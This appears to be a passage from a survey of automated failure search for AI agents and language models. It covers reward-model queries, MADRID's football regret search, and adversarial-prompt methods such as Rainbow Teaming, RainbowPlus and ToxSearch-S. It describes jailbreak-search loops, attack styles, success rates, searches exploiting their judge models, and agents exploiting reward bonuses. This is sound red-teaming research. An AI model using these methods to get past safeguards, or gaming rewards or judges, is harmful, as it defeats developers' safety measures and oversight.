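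The search missed an exploit of a hand-written bonus that Rahtz and colleagues had added for eating an apple. The agent received this bonus when the predicted reward rose and then suddenly dropped, as it would when an apple disappeared. The agent sometimes collected the bonus repeatedly by walking up to an apple and turning sharply away. The high-reward queries had maximised the reward model's output without the bonus, so nothing steered the search towards showing this exploit to the labeller. A search for exploits should use the full reward that the deployed agent will maximise.

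The predicted video was also unreliable. Apples flickered in and out of view, and long predictions sometimes became a jumble of colours. The instructions told labellers to give a score of zero when they couldn't tell what was happening. That is sensible for training, but it means they would score a dangerous behaviour in a blurred clip as neutral.

Clearer video wouldn't help with behaviour that is too complex to judge. Reddy and colleagues cite running a public transit system and choosing a sequence of drug treatments, where a person may not be able to tell whether a decision was good. Rahtz and colleagues add that future AI systems may tamper with their rewards in ways people can't recognise. Both papers suggest methods that help people evaluate complex behaviour, but neither tests one.

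### Choosing varied behaviour to label

More recent work still chooses behaviour for people to label, but usually asks them to compare two clips. Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025), in *PB²*, point out that an agent trained on the current reward model tends to produce similar clips, so each new comparison adds less information. They train three agents. One maximises predicted reward. The other two earn a bonus when a separate network can identify from a state which agent visited it, but only while their predicted reward is at least 90% of the first agent's.

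In one navigation problem, a leading single-agent method was still stuck in a poor region after 20 labels, but the three agents escaped. In a maze, the varied agents came last of five methods with 8 labels but first with 20. The varied agents helped most when the simulated labeller answered close comparisons at random, presumably because distinct clips are easier to tell apart. The 90% rule keeps the clips relevant but discourages behaviour with low predicted reward, which was the most useful kind in Car Racing.

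*Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason why choosing pairs of trajectories that are both uncertain and far from earlier pairs can fail. Two nearly identical trajectories always look uncertain, because the model predicts an even chance of preferring either, but comparing them provides almost no information. Distance from earlier pairs alone generally gave poor results. Adding the distance between the two trajectories in a pair gave the most consistent results in tests on a simulated system of oscillating masses. The developers of Hodoscope, a tool for sorting AI agents' logs, report a similar problem with distance alone.

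A search can also vary the situation. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) generates new environments together with pairs of trajectories. It samples several guesses about what a person wants and looks for an environment in which those guesses would lead to visibly different behaviour. In experiments and a user study, it learned people's preferences more accurately and from fewer comparisons than earlier methods. It is a good way to choose among the sampled guesses, but it does not specifically search for behaviours that none of them account for.

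Labelling can be quick when the behaviour is simple. In *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025), people familiar with the task gave 1,400 labels in an hour. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026), they gave 400 in about 20 minutes. Both projects train an agent to learn varied skills and use feedback to steer it towards the ones people care about. The 2026 interface showed each path as a still image and let the labeller mark it "Irrelevant" or add a category. Adding categories suits unjudged behaviour because people can name something that wasn't already on the list. But the labellers were the researchers themselves, and three seconds per label is plausible only for behaviour as simple to view as a line on a map.

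Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) drop the automatic search in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*. They object that ReQueST's loop takes a lot of computing and keeps the user waiting between queries. In their method, a person drives a car inside the learned simulator for a few minutes and crashes it on purpose. The program then draws random pairs of clips from this drive, and the person says which clip is better and whether safety was the reason. In tests with real users, this method greatly reduced computing time and sometimes improved the final driving. The answers about safety could also make the deployed agent safer.

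That may well be the better way to train a driver, but for review it brings back the problem diversity-seeking search was supposed to solve, because the person will mostly steer into hazards they can already imagine.

### Better world models

All of these learned simulators have errors, and a program that optimises a trajectory inside one may exploit them. *RENEW* (2026) uses people's preferences to repair the simulator. With 1,600 preference labels, it reduced prediction errors in existing world models. Learning a world model from preferences alone required far more labels, about a million from a simulated labeller, to match what could be learned from 1,000 recorded transitions.

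Simulated video has also improved a great deal since the shimmering apples. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) adapted Google's Veo video model to predict what a two-armed robot would do. They kept each finished policy fixed and varied the scene. People scored the predicted videos, and the scores ranked eight policies accurately compared with real trials, but the predicted success rates were lower than the real ones. The videos lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere.

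The team then used the simulator for red-teaming. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and when told to close a laptop, it did so with scissors still inside. The team rebuilt both scenes with props, and the real robot did the same.

This search looked for a kind of problem the team had roughly chosen in advance, rather than for novelty. An AI model kept only scenes that contained a hazard and an ambiguous instruction. People watching ordinary test videos noticed a less expected failure. When the robot was asked to put an unfamiliar pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a banana instead.

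## MADRID and the failures of a football policy

The team that tested Gemini's robots had to tell an AI model roughly what a hazard looks like. When a task has a score, a search does not need that description, because it can look for situations in which another policy would have scored better. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues tried this on simulated football in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024). Their method, MADRID, keeps a trained policy fixed and varies the positions from which play starts.

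Lin, Huang and colleagues trained the policy, TiZero, for 45 days in Google Research Football, an eleven-a-side football video game (*TiZero*, 2023). One neural network controls all ten outfield players, and a simple program controls the goalkeeper. TiZero learned by playing against earlier copies of itself. *Improving Sample Efficiency in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Simulated Football Games* (2025) still called it state of the art. It won 85% of its evaluation matches and lost 6.5%, so anyone who reviewed it by watching ordinary matches would mostly have seen it win.

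### Regret as fitness

A situation in MADRID is a list of 42 numbers, the coordinates of the 20 outfield players and the ball. Play runs for 128 steps (about 13 seconds) or until a side scores. A side gets 1 for scoring, −1 for conceding and 0 if there is no goal.

MADRID plays each situation in two ways. A reference policy takes one side against TiZero, and then TiZero takes over that side and plays against itself. TiZero's regret is the difference between the two results:

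regret(θ) = V(reference, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero)

Here θ is the starting situation, and V(A, B) is the average result for policy A when it plays policy B from there. The simulator has some randomness, so MADRID averages over four runs.

If the reference scores in three of its four runs and the other ends without a goal, its value is 3/4 = 0.75. If TiZero, starting from the same position, scores once, concedes once and has two runs without a goal, its value is 0. The regret is then 0.75 − 0 = 0.75. Regret can range from −2 to 2. Samvelyan and colleagues single out one situation with a regret of 1.75, so in seven of the eight runs either the reference scored or TiZero conceded.

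MADRID looks for positions where TiZero has high regret, meaning it does much worse than a perfect policy would. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) explains that regret is low in easy situations, because the policy does well, and in impossible ones, because the best policy fails too. A search that counted goals against TiZero instead would fill up with hopeless positions, such as an opponent standing with the ball in front of an empty net. Nobody has a perfect football policy, so MADRID compares TiZero with 51 imperfect ones, which gives a lower bound on the true regret. Three are bots that come with the game, and the other 48 are versions of TiZero saved during its training.

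### The archive and CMA-ME

MADRID stores situations in a MAP-Elites grid. Two axes give the ball's starting position, with the pitch divided into 160 cells, and a third gives the reference policy. MADRID keeps the situation with the highest regret found for each of the 8,160 combinations.

The position of the ball is easy to understand, but it is a crude descriptor because it leaves out what TiZero does next. Different mistakes compete for one place if they start with the ball in the same cell and have the same reference, and one kind of mistake can fill dozens of places. *EvoDriver* instead sorted its tests by how the self-driving car responded.

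To vary the situations, MADRID uses CMA-ME, a version of MAP-Elites that Fontaine, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Covariance Matrix Adaptation for the Rapid Illumination of Behavior Space*. Plain MAP-Elites adds random noise whose shape never changes. CMA-ME runs several small searches called emitters, which learn from the changes that worked:

1. The emitter draws a batch of candidates from a cloud around its current centre.
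2. It ranks those that improved the archive. Candidates that filled an empty cell come first, in order of fitness, followed by those that beat an occupant, in order of how much they beat it by.
3. It moves its centre towards the best of them and reshapes the cloud to match.
4. If no candidate improved the archive, it starts again from a stored candidate picked at random.

For example, if regret rises when the striker and the ball move forward together, the emitter starts to move them together. Fontaine and colleagues tested CMA-ME on strategies for the card game Hearthstone, where its QD-score was more than double that of plain MAP-Elites. MADRID used four emitters, and a run of 5,000 iterations took about eight and a half days.

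### What the search found

Samvelyan and colleagues compared MADRID with two baselines. One drew random situations and kept no archive. Its average regret was slightly below zero, because TiZero was better than the reference policies in random positions. The other kept the same kind of archive as MADRID but drew every new situation from scratch. It did about as well as MADRID early on and then fell behind, which suggests that building on stored situations helped MADRID find ones with higher regret.

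In about 90% of the situations MADRID found, a nominally weaker policy did better than TiZero. The reference policy scored against TiZero about 70% of the time, and most of the remaining runs ended without a goal. Later versions of TiZero exposed larger failures than earlier ones, and the built-in bots did about as well as versions from the middle of training.

The 90% is a share of situations that the search selected because TiZero did badly in them, so it doesn't estimate how often TiZero errs in a match. Players in these situations can also start in arrangements that a real match would rarely produce. Because the archive keeps the highest of many noisy four-run averages, some of its regret scores are probably inflated by luck. Rerunning the final situations would correct for this.

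The replays are more convincing than the percentages. Samvelyan and colleagues describe eleven kinds of mistake, and for many of them the reference policy shows what TiZero could have done:

| Situation | TiZero | Reference policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A teammate is offside | passes to the teammate and gives away a free kick | runs at the goal and scores |
| The ball is at a narrow angle to the goal | shoots, and the goalkeeper blocks it | moves to a better position first |
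| A teammate is better placed | shoots anyway | passes, and the teammate scores |
| A clear chance to shoot | shoots while sprinting and often misses | stops sprinting, then scores |
| The ball is closer than the goalkeeper can reach in time | runs backwards | gets to the ball and scores |

TiZero also shot into its own goal, ran back and forth with the ball, and sent nearly the whole team towards its own goal, leaving one attacker alone at the other end.

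The offside passes are surprising because Lin and colleagues had included markers for potentially offside teammates in TiZero's input. Samvelyan and colleagues conclude that TiZero lacks a deep understanding of the rules. A narrower reading is that TiZero had not learned to use these markers, at least in these positions.

Another mistake shows how self-play can hide a weakness. TiZero's defenders try to block opponents instead of tackling them. In one replay, an opponent walks slowly past three defenders and scores. TiZero's players always sprint, and it usually trained against copies of itself, so its defenders had probably met few slow attackers.

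Samvelyan and colleagues found these mistakes by viewing the highest-ranked situations across all the reference policies. They don't report how many replays they watched, how many people watched them or how long it took. Watching both TiZero's run and the reference's run once for every situation in a full archive would take about 58 hours. Sorting by regret makes this manageable, but a strange behaviour that doesn't worsen the score will be near the bottom of the list.

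### What regret can and cannot mark

MADRID found mistakes such as passing to an offside player and three defenders failing to stop an opponent walking with the ball. It used only the score and some other policies, so nobody had to specify these mistakes in advance. It also gives reviewers a replay of better play from the same position, which makes the mistake much easier to recognise.

People had already judged mistakes like these, though. Any football coach could have said beforehand that own goals are bad. But people hadn't anticipated that this policy would make these mistakes, or in which positions. Samvelyan and colleagues call the weaknesses "previously unnoticed", which seems fair.

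Regret also misses any fault that all the reference policies share. This is a serious problem here because 48 of the 51 are earlier versions of the policy under test. If none of those versions learned to defend against a certain pass, and the three bots never play it, then no reference policy does better and the fault goes undetected. A more varied set of references would help.

Conduct that wins but is unacceptable is a harder problem, because regret doesn't measure anything the score leaves out. Suppose the imaginary delivery robot is scored on speed. If it rides in traffic while the reference robots stay on the pavement, it beats them, so its regret is negative and the search moves away from the situations that reviewers need to see. If the reference robots ride in traffic instead, the search will report the careful robot as a failure. Rainbow Teaming, which grew out of this work, tests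 language models. Conversations have no goals to count, so it has to score failures in another way.

### Searching without a reference policy

Robots that follow written instructions are now a common target for this kind of search. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the robot's own occasional successes, instead of a reference policy, to show that a task is possible. Its method, Q-DEG, varies 25 numbers that set the positions of objects, the camera, the lighting and the colours. The robot tries each scene four times, and the scene's fitness is the share of attempts that fail, or 0 if all four fail.

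This solution is neat, but it discards some of the worst failures. A robot that succeeds one time in five will fail all four attempts about 41% of the time, and Q-DEG will then treat the scene as harmless. Q-DEG also can't distinguish an impossible scene from a possible one in which this robot always fails. Zhao and colleagues wanted successful attempts to use as training data, so the rule suits their purpose better than it would suit a reviewer's.

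Q-DEG's descriptor is more interesting for review. It records activity inside the robot's network at the start of each attempt, compresses it to two numbers and sorts scenes by those. Two scenes count as different if the network reacts to them differently, and nobody has to choose the axes. But the two numbers keep only about half of the variation, and it is unclear how a reviewer should interpret them. In tests on three robot models, a search that only maximised failures tended to return to a few similar scenes, while Q-DEG found more varied ones and, on the most robust model, more of them.

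### DreamTest and counting distinct failures

Running every candidate in a simulator is slow. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) saves time with a surrogate, a learned model that predicts which tests will fail. Like ReQueST, it learns a world model from recordings, here the log of the agent's training. Given a starting situation, DreamTest predicts several ways the episode could unfold and estimates how likely each is to end in failure. A search then picks 50 situations to run in the real simulator.

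Xu and colleagues tested agents that park a car, keep a humanoid robot upright and drive a small car around a track. They counted a failure as novel only if its starting situation didn't match that of a failure already in the training log. For each surrogate, the table gives the average number of novel failures among the 50 tests with the best search method.

| Agent | DreamTest | Best rival surrogate |
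| --- | --- | --- |
| Parking | 14.5 | 11.2 |
| Humanoid | 21.5 | 17.6 |
| DonkeyCar, the small car | 12.2 | 6.8 |

The difference for the humanoid could be chance. Random testing found fewer than one novel failure for each of the two cars.

A search can find the same crash many times, so Xu and colleagues also grouped failures by what the agent did: the path of the car being parked, the height of the humanoid's torso, or the small car's distance from the centre of the road. The count depends on how finely the failures are divided, so they repeated it for every number of groups from 2 to 40. DreamTest usually covered the most groups. This is a better measure of variety than MADRID's ball positions, because it compares what happened after the start. Xu and colleagues caution that the groups are only proxies for distinct faults, and two crashes with the same path can have different causes.

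A good predictor can narrow a search. On DonkeyCar, Xu and colleagues also combined DreamTest with a genetic algorithm that started from known failures. This combination produced 36.8 failures per run, but 33 of these exactly repeated failures in the log, and the novel ones covered only 1.1 groups on average. When DreamTest instead ranked 3,000 fresh candidates, the novel failures covered 4.8 groups. The accurate surrogate probably kept the genetic algorithm close to a known crash.

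DreamTest still needs a definition of failure, such as a collision or a fall. It would miss a car that frightens a pedestrian and then parks perfectly, unless the definition covered frightening pedestrians.

### Choosing which candidates to vary

MADRID uses the situations stored in its archive as stepping stones to new ones, which suggests spending more of the search on the promising ones. Calamita, Mendicini and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *From Admission to Retention*. They used a QD algorithm whose archive has a fixed number of places but no grid, and looked for signs that a candidate's offspring would last in the archive.

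In archives with 1,024 places, candidates with few ancestors tended to produce offspring that entered the archive, and candidates with many ancestors tended to produce offspring that were still there 1,000 generations later. But favouring either kind of candidate worked no better than picking at random.

On a simulated walking robot, a moderate preference for parents with high fitness matched random picking, but a strong preference cut the QD-score by 43.6% with 1,024 places and by 64.4% with 4,096. Coverage fell from nearly 100% to 52%, while the best fitness hardly changed.

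Calamita and colleagues used standard tests with a robot arm and two walking robots, so their result may not carry over to a search for failures. If it does, a team that keeps varying the situations with the highest regret could lose half the variety in its archive. Reviewers watch the top of the list, which would look as good as before.

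## Rainbow Teaming and archives of adversarial prompts

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) searched for a language model's failures and used another language model to judge which of two replies was worse. Like MADRID, which several of the same researchers had built, it kept the tested system fixed and stored that system's worst failures in a grid.

The candidates are adversarial prompts, messages meant to make a model produce something its developers trained it to refuse. The grid crosses ten risk categories, such as fraud, self-harm and terrorism, with ten attack styles, such as role play and slang, which makes 100 cells. The search uses three language models. The mutator rewrites prompts, the target is the model under test, and the judge compares the target's replies. Each round goes as follows:

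1. Pick a stored prompt at random, and pick a different cell to aim for, favouring cells where the search has done badly so far.
2. Have the mutator rewrite the prompt for the new cell's risk category, and then for its attack style.
3. Discard the new prompt if its wording is too close to its parent's.
4. Send it to the target and record the reply.
5. Show the judge this reply and the reply to the prompt already stored in that cell, and ask which is more harmful.
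6. Keep whichever prompt drew the more harmful reply.

Unlike ordinary MAP-Elites, Rainbow Teaming chooses the cell first and puts the new prompt there without checking that it belongs. Samvelyan and colleagues reasonably argue that a classifier can mislabel prompts and that a mutator without instructions might miss whole categories. But the label then records what the mutator was instructed to write, which may differ from what it wrote.

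### Success rates, stepping stones and copies

Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search for 2,000 rounds against small open models from 2023 and 2024, so the results are dated. GPT-4, which was not used in the search, classified the replies to about 92% of the prompts in the final archives as unsafe for Meta's Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B. The figure was 98% for Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Larger versions of Llama 2 were no more resistant, with at least 90% of prompts succeeding. Each round processed at least 16 prompts, so the 100 prompts in each archive were selected from at least 32,000.

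Two baselines tested whether the stored prompts helped. One wrote every new prompt from scratch, without using the archive. The other rewrote stored prompts but never moved them to a different cell. Both had lower success rates than the full method, which suggests that a prompt that works for one kind of harm is a useful starting point for finding one that works for another.

Samvelyan and colleagues also searched for trivia questions that Llama 2-chat 7B answers wrongly. With stepping stones, the search filled 97% of the cells and reached an average fitness of 0.91 out of 1, compared with 90% and 0.79 without them.

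The wording check in step 3 matters more than it might seem. It discarded about 24% of the new prompts. Without it, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the archive filled up with near copies:

| | With the check | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success rate | 92% | 99% |
| Overlap in wording between prompts (self-BLEU, lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| How many times smaller the archive becomes when compressed | 3.1 | 6.35 |

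Repetitive text compresses well, so the last row shows how repetitive the unchecked archive was. The categories overlap, and one effective prompt with small changes can fill many cells. A reviewer who looked only at the grid would see failures of nearly every kind, though many might come from the same weakness. Samvelyan and colleagues point out that finding such a prompt would still be useful, because it would reveal a failure that doesn't depend on the category.

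### The repair test

Samvelyan and colleagues tested how well developers can fix what a search finds. They ran the search 15 times against Llama 2-chat 7B, which gave them 1,500 prompts in 15 archives. They paired the prompts from 12 of the archives with safe refusals written by a larger Llama model, and fine-tuned (further trained) the target on these pairs. Then they tested the fine-tuned model on the 300 prompts from the other three archives.

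| Test | Before fine-tuning | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts from the three held-out archives | 92% | 0.3% |
| A fresh search of 2,000 rounds | 92% | 39% |

Only one of the 300 prompts in the first test (0.3%) succeeded against the repaired model, which also kept nearly all its ability at school mathematics and general knowledge. But when Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search again against the repaired model, 39% of the final prompts succeeded.

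The results differ because only the fresh search could adapt to the repaired model. The held-out prompts were new to the model, but the same search had produced them against the same unrepaired target, so they probably exploited the same weaknesses as the training prompts. The fresh search could drop whatever the repaired model now refused and build on whatever still worked. Each archived prompt is one example of a weakness, and training on many of them blocked the kinds of attack that the first search had used but did not block all others.

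A developer who reports only the first test will therefore badly overstate how safe the model has become. The second test is better, but even 39% may be too low, because the fresh search used the same mutator and the same 100 cells, and a different attacker might do better.

The fine-tuning still helped a lot. The attack success rate fell from 92% to 39%, and the success rate of PAIR, a different automated attack that the fine-tuning had not used, fell from 14% to 0%. Samvelyan and colleagues expect that alternating between search and fine-tuning would make the model more robust still. This seems likely, but they didn't try it.

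### Judge models compared with people

All these figures depend on AI models recognising unsafe replies. To check how well they do this, four of the authors labelled 100 replies as safe or unsafe in a single session, without knowing how the models had rated them. They used the same list of harms as Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier. Any two of the four agreed on 83% of replies on average. GPT-4 agreed with a person on 81%, and Llama Guard on 78%.

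Samvelyan and colleagues conclude that the models are good proxies for human evaluation. That is fair for GPT-4, but the raw agreement percentages overstate how well Llama Guard matches people. People marked 70% of the replies unsafe, GPT-4 marked 66% and Llama Guard marked 77%. Labellers who assigned labels at random at these rates would often agree. The last column below applies the standard correction for this, (agreement − chance) ÷ (1 − chance), which gives 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

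| Pair | Agreement | Agreement by chance | Corrected agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two people | 83% | 58% | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 and a person | 81% | 56% | 0.56 |
| Llama Guard and a person | 78% | 61% | 0.44 |

With only 100 replies these are rough estimates, but Llama Guard seems noticeably further from people than people are from each other.

The choice of judge can also greatly change the measured success rate. When the target had older instructions that stressed safety, the success rate was 51% as judged by GPT-4 and 74% as judged by Llama Guard. In another test, Samvelyan and colleagues aimed 1,000 prompts at 100 harmful behaviours from a public benchmark. There were 66 successes according to Llama Guard and 8 according to the benchmark's own classifier.

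A bigger danger is that the search will exploit its judge. Samvelyan and colleagues tried replacing the comparison in step 5 with Llama Guard's estimate of the probability that a reply is unsafe. The prompts in the archive soon reached the maximum score, and the archive hardly changed after that. Llama Guard rated these prompts as more successful than those from the usual method, but GPT-4 rated them as less successful, and people who read them also found them worse. A comparison has no maximum score, so the usual method can keep improving its prompts.

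The cybersecurity test probably shows the same problem. Its grid crossed ten tactics used in cyberattacks with ten ranges of prompt length, and an automatic method called CyberSecEval decided whether a reply was malicious. According to CyberSecEval, 100% of the prompts succeeded against all four targets. Human experts who checked one run found success rates of 94%, 92%, 80% and 80%. The search had used essentially the same method to choose its prompts, so it could have collected prompts whose replies CyberSecEval wrongly judged malicious.

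Judge models therefore do save labour, but people need to check a sample of what the search keeps. Checking a judge beforehand on ordinary replies isn't enough, because the search selects for unusual replies that the judge gets wrong.

### New examples of known wrongs

The main objection to using Rainbow Teaming to find unanticipated behaviour is that people chose its ten risk categories in advance. Samvelyan and colleagues list this as a limitation, calling the categories "pre-defined and fixed". The judge's instructions also describe what makes a reply harmful. The search can find a new prompt that gets a model to assist a fraudster, but people had already decided that models shouldn't do that.

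Suppose a model gradually persuades lonely users to stop seeing their friends. None of the ten categories clearly covers this, so the mutator would never receive an instruction to look for it. If such a reply turned up by accident, the judge would compare it with a reply that explained how to commit a crime, and would presumably discard it.

The best reply is that people can know that a behaviour is wrong without knowing all the ways to produce it. Meta had already trained the Llama models to refuse harmful requests, yet prompts in about 92 of the 100 cells still drew harmful responses. The developers knew what they wanted to prevent but evidently had not anticipated these ways of causing it. The same was true of the mistakes MADRID found, and a team about to release a model would want to know about such ways of causing failures.

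Defenders can add that the method does not require this grid. The trivia search used topic, question word and length as its axes. Its judge compared the target's answer with a larger model's, much as MADRID compared TiZero with a reference policy, so nobody had to list the errors in advance.

This argument works for edge cases and exploits, but not for behaviour that people have not yet judged. Changing the axes changes which kinds of prompts the search explores, but somebody still has to define a bad response for the judge. Even in the trivia search, people had already decided that wrong answers were bad.

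The replies that divided the human labellers are probably the closest thing to unjudged behaviour in these experiments. Two people using the same written list disagreed about one reply in six, so the list doesn't settle those cases. Reviewers could discuss them and write a clearer rule, but Rainbow Teaming tends to discard them, because a blatant reply replaces a borderline one in the same cell. A team that wanted the borderline cases could store the replies on which several judges disagree, much as ReQueST does with its uncertainty queries.

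### More prompts in the same grid

*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) lets each cell hold multiple prompts, keeping every one whose reply has more than a 60% probability of being unsafe according to a judge model. Against one model, Ministral 8B, it collected an average of 10,418 prompts, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming.

This should preserve some of the weaker candidates that Rainbow Teaming discards. But Dang and colleagues measured variety only on the best prompt from each cell, and found about as much as Rainbow Teaming had. It is unclear how much variety the other 10,000 prompts add. They also replaced comparisons with scores, the change that had let the earlier search exploit Llama Guard. A small version of Llama Guard guided their search and a larger version measured its success. The two may well make the same mistakes, so an unrelated judge would have been a better test.

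On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, RainbowPlus had an average success rate of 81.1% across 12 models, most of them small open models. This was 3.9 percentage points higher than the best of nine rival methods. On the two commercial models, it succeeded on 29% of requests for GPT-4o Mini and 6% for GPT-4.1 Nano. The strongest rival reached 20.5% on GPT-4.1 Nano.

When Dang and colleagues reran Rainbow Teaming, it reached success rates of about 3% to 64%, depending on the target and the starting prompts, compared with more than 90% in the original experiments. They used different targets, half as many rounds and a much smaller mutator, with 3 billion parameters instead of 70 billion. A reviewer therefore can't tell from a low success rate alone whether the target is robust or the attacker is weak.

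RainbowPlus keeps the fixed categories. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that people must still define the axes by hand, and that this makes the method harder to adapt to new kinds of harm.

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, trained models to write the attacks. Their grid has 14 risk categories and 11 attack styles, or 154 cells, which they divide by style among four attacker models. An attacker earns the reward

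reward = P(reply falls in the requested risk category) × P(prompt has the requested style) × P(reply is unsafe)

averaged over the target's replies. If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the reward is 0.36. An attacker that writes a very effective prompt in the wrong style earns little, so it has to learn all the styles assigned to it.

This method measures which cell a prompt belongs in, whereas Rainbow Teaming assumes that its prompts belong in the cells where it files them. When Wang and colleagues used judge models to sort the prompts from every method, their own attackers covered 96% to 98% of the cells, and Rainbow Teaming covered 40% to 66%. Some of the gap may reflect how they ran Rainbow Teaming, but it suggests that many of its prompts did not belong in their assigned cells. The original Rainbow Teaming experiments partly checked risk categories, since Llama Guard counted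 a success only if the reply matched the cell's category, but they did not check attack styles.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether their results depended on the model that labelled the styles, by having a different model relabel the prompts and recalculating the QD-score. The score fell from 102.2 to 96.2 on one target, from 93.9 to 91.9 on another and from 130.2 to 117.4 on the third, but their method still scored higher than the two other trained attackers they compared it with. This is good evidence that the variety doesn't depend on which model labels the prompts, though both models chose from the same 11 styles. They suggest that descriptors trained on people's feedback could replace these categories, but have not tested this.

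### A grid built into the candidates

The workshop paper *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) builds the categories into the candidates. The search assembles each attack from a list of six strategies and a list of six ways of encoding text. These lists form two axes of the grid, and six ranges of prompt length form the third, which gives 216 cells.

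The main finding is that four models failed in different ways. The highest score was 1.0 for Devstral, a small coding model without dedicated safety training, 0.8 for GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 0.4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o mini and Gemini were vulnerable to different combinations of strategy and encoding. A developer could use such a map to see which defences are weak, and Mitra reasonably argues that it is more useful than a single safety score.

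The scores are crude. A program scored each reply by looking for standard refusal phrases, and it misclassified about 12% of the 50 replies that were checked by hand. Every attack also used the same vague placeholder request, which avoided producing harmful material but meant that a model could comply without revealing anything dangerous. Claude's replies were all ambiguous and all scored 0.4, so the search had no basis for favouring one attack over another. A judge that could tell a polite redirection from partial help might have given the replies different scores.

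The search filled 36 of the 216 cells, or 16.7%. Prompt length depends largely on the strategy and the encoding, so many of the empty cells may be impossible to fill. The list has only 36 combinations of main strategy and encoding. With a population of 30 over 30 generations, the search ran about 900 tests per model, enough to try every combination 25 times. At this size, testing each combination in turn might have worked as well, and the search could not find a strategy that wasn't on the list.

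### Groups without a preset grid

*Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) is the most direct attempt to do without preset categories. Its method, ToxSearch-S, groups similar prompts into "species" during the search. The highest-scoring prompt in each species is its leader. A new prompt joins the species with the nearest leader if the distance between them is below 0.25. Otherwise it waits in a reserve, where it may later start a new species.

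The distance combines the prompt and the reply:

distance = 0.7 × difference in the prompts' meaning + 0.3 × difference in the replies' moderation scores

Both differences run from 0 to 1. Suppose a new prompt differs from a leader by 0.2 in meaning. If their replies differ by 0.2, the distance is 0.14 + 0.06 = 0.20 and the prompt joins. If the replies differ by 0.5, the distance is 0.14 + 0.15 = 0.29 and it stays out. Two prompts with similar meanings can therefore be separated because the target responded to them differently. None of the fixed grids above would capture that difference unless the reply also changed risk category.

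In five runs, ToxSearch-S produced between 12 and 28 species and reached a peak toxicity of 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.47 for the same search without species. In a more careful comparison, *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) ran ToxSearch-S, the version without species and RainbowPlus seven times each, with 1,000 evaluations per run. They found no reliable difference in peak toxicity between the three methods, and ToxSearch-S had the lowest median.

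Which method produced more varied prompts depended on how Shelar and Desell measured variety. The most toxic prompts from RainbowPlus were further apart on average, while those from ToxSearch-S formed more separate clusters. A reviewer might prefer the clusters, because one example from each could represent the rest, provided that the clusters correspond to real differences in behaviour.

That condition is hard to guarantee. In November 2026, *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* compared two ways of measuring similarity between prompts. One used a model that turns each text into numbers representing its meaning, and the other used a model that estimates whether one text implies another. On the same 3,139 prompts, the first produced species that mostly kept to one topic. The second, combined with a method that links each prompt to its close neighbours,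 produced a few huge species with mixed topics. Linking neighbours can put two very different prompts in the same species if a chain of similar prompts connects them.

Shelar and Desell then ran full searches, with ten runs of 2,000 evaluations per configuration. Combined with the linking method, the two similarity measures reached the same highest median score, but the high-scoring species stayed spread across the starting topics with the first measure and were mostly variants of a few with the second. The variety of the top prompts fell during the search in every configuration, and keeping more species did not reliably keep more variety.

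Speciation therefore removes the need to list attack types, but somebody still has to choose a similarity measure. With a list, a reviewer can at least read the names and object to them. Shelar and Desell have not had people check whether the species make sense, though they suggest it as future work.

ToxSearch-S still selects prompts by a narrow criterion, a single toxicity score from an automatic moderation service. A polite reply that talked someone out of seeing a doctor would probably score close to zero. The search might place that reply in a species of its own, but would be unlikely to build on it, and the reply would rank far below the insults that a reviewer would read first.

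## Automated Capability Discovery and invented tasks

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, wanted to find abilities and failures that nobody had thought to test. They had one language model, the "scientist", invent tasks for another, the "subject", and recorded which tasks the subject could do. The same model can play both parts. Automated Capability Discovery (ACD) doesn't need a toxicity score or a list of harms.

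### One round

The archive starts with trivial tasks, such as repeating the message "Hello, world!". Each round then goes as follows:

1. Show the scientist the code of a task the subject has solved, with summaries of several others, and ask for something new that could reveal a surprising ability or failure.
2. Have the scientist write two related tasks in Python, with instructions for the subject and a rule for marking its answers.
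3. Let the subject try them, and let the scientist revise them up to five times to correct errors or adjust the difficulty.
4. Turn a description of the tasks into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and find the five closest entries in the archive.
5. Show GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the new entry beside those five and ask whether it is "interestingly new". Discard it if the answer is no.
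6. Test the subject five times and store the result. The threshold for a success is 60%.

One of the invented tasks was to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4. A line of code can check whether the answer is 12. Tasks such as writing a story or a contract have no single right answer, so their marking rule uses GPT-4o as the judge.

Step 5 removes near-duplicates. ToxSearch-S used a fixed distance to decide whether two prompts were similar, but here the distance only selects the five neighbours, and GPT-4o decides. Its instructions mention the subject area, the difficulty, the ability tested and whether the subject succeeded. A task much like an old one can therefore be kept if the subject solved the old one but failed the new one.

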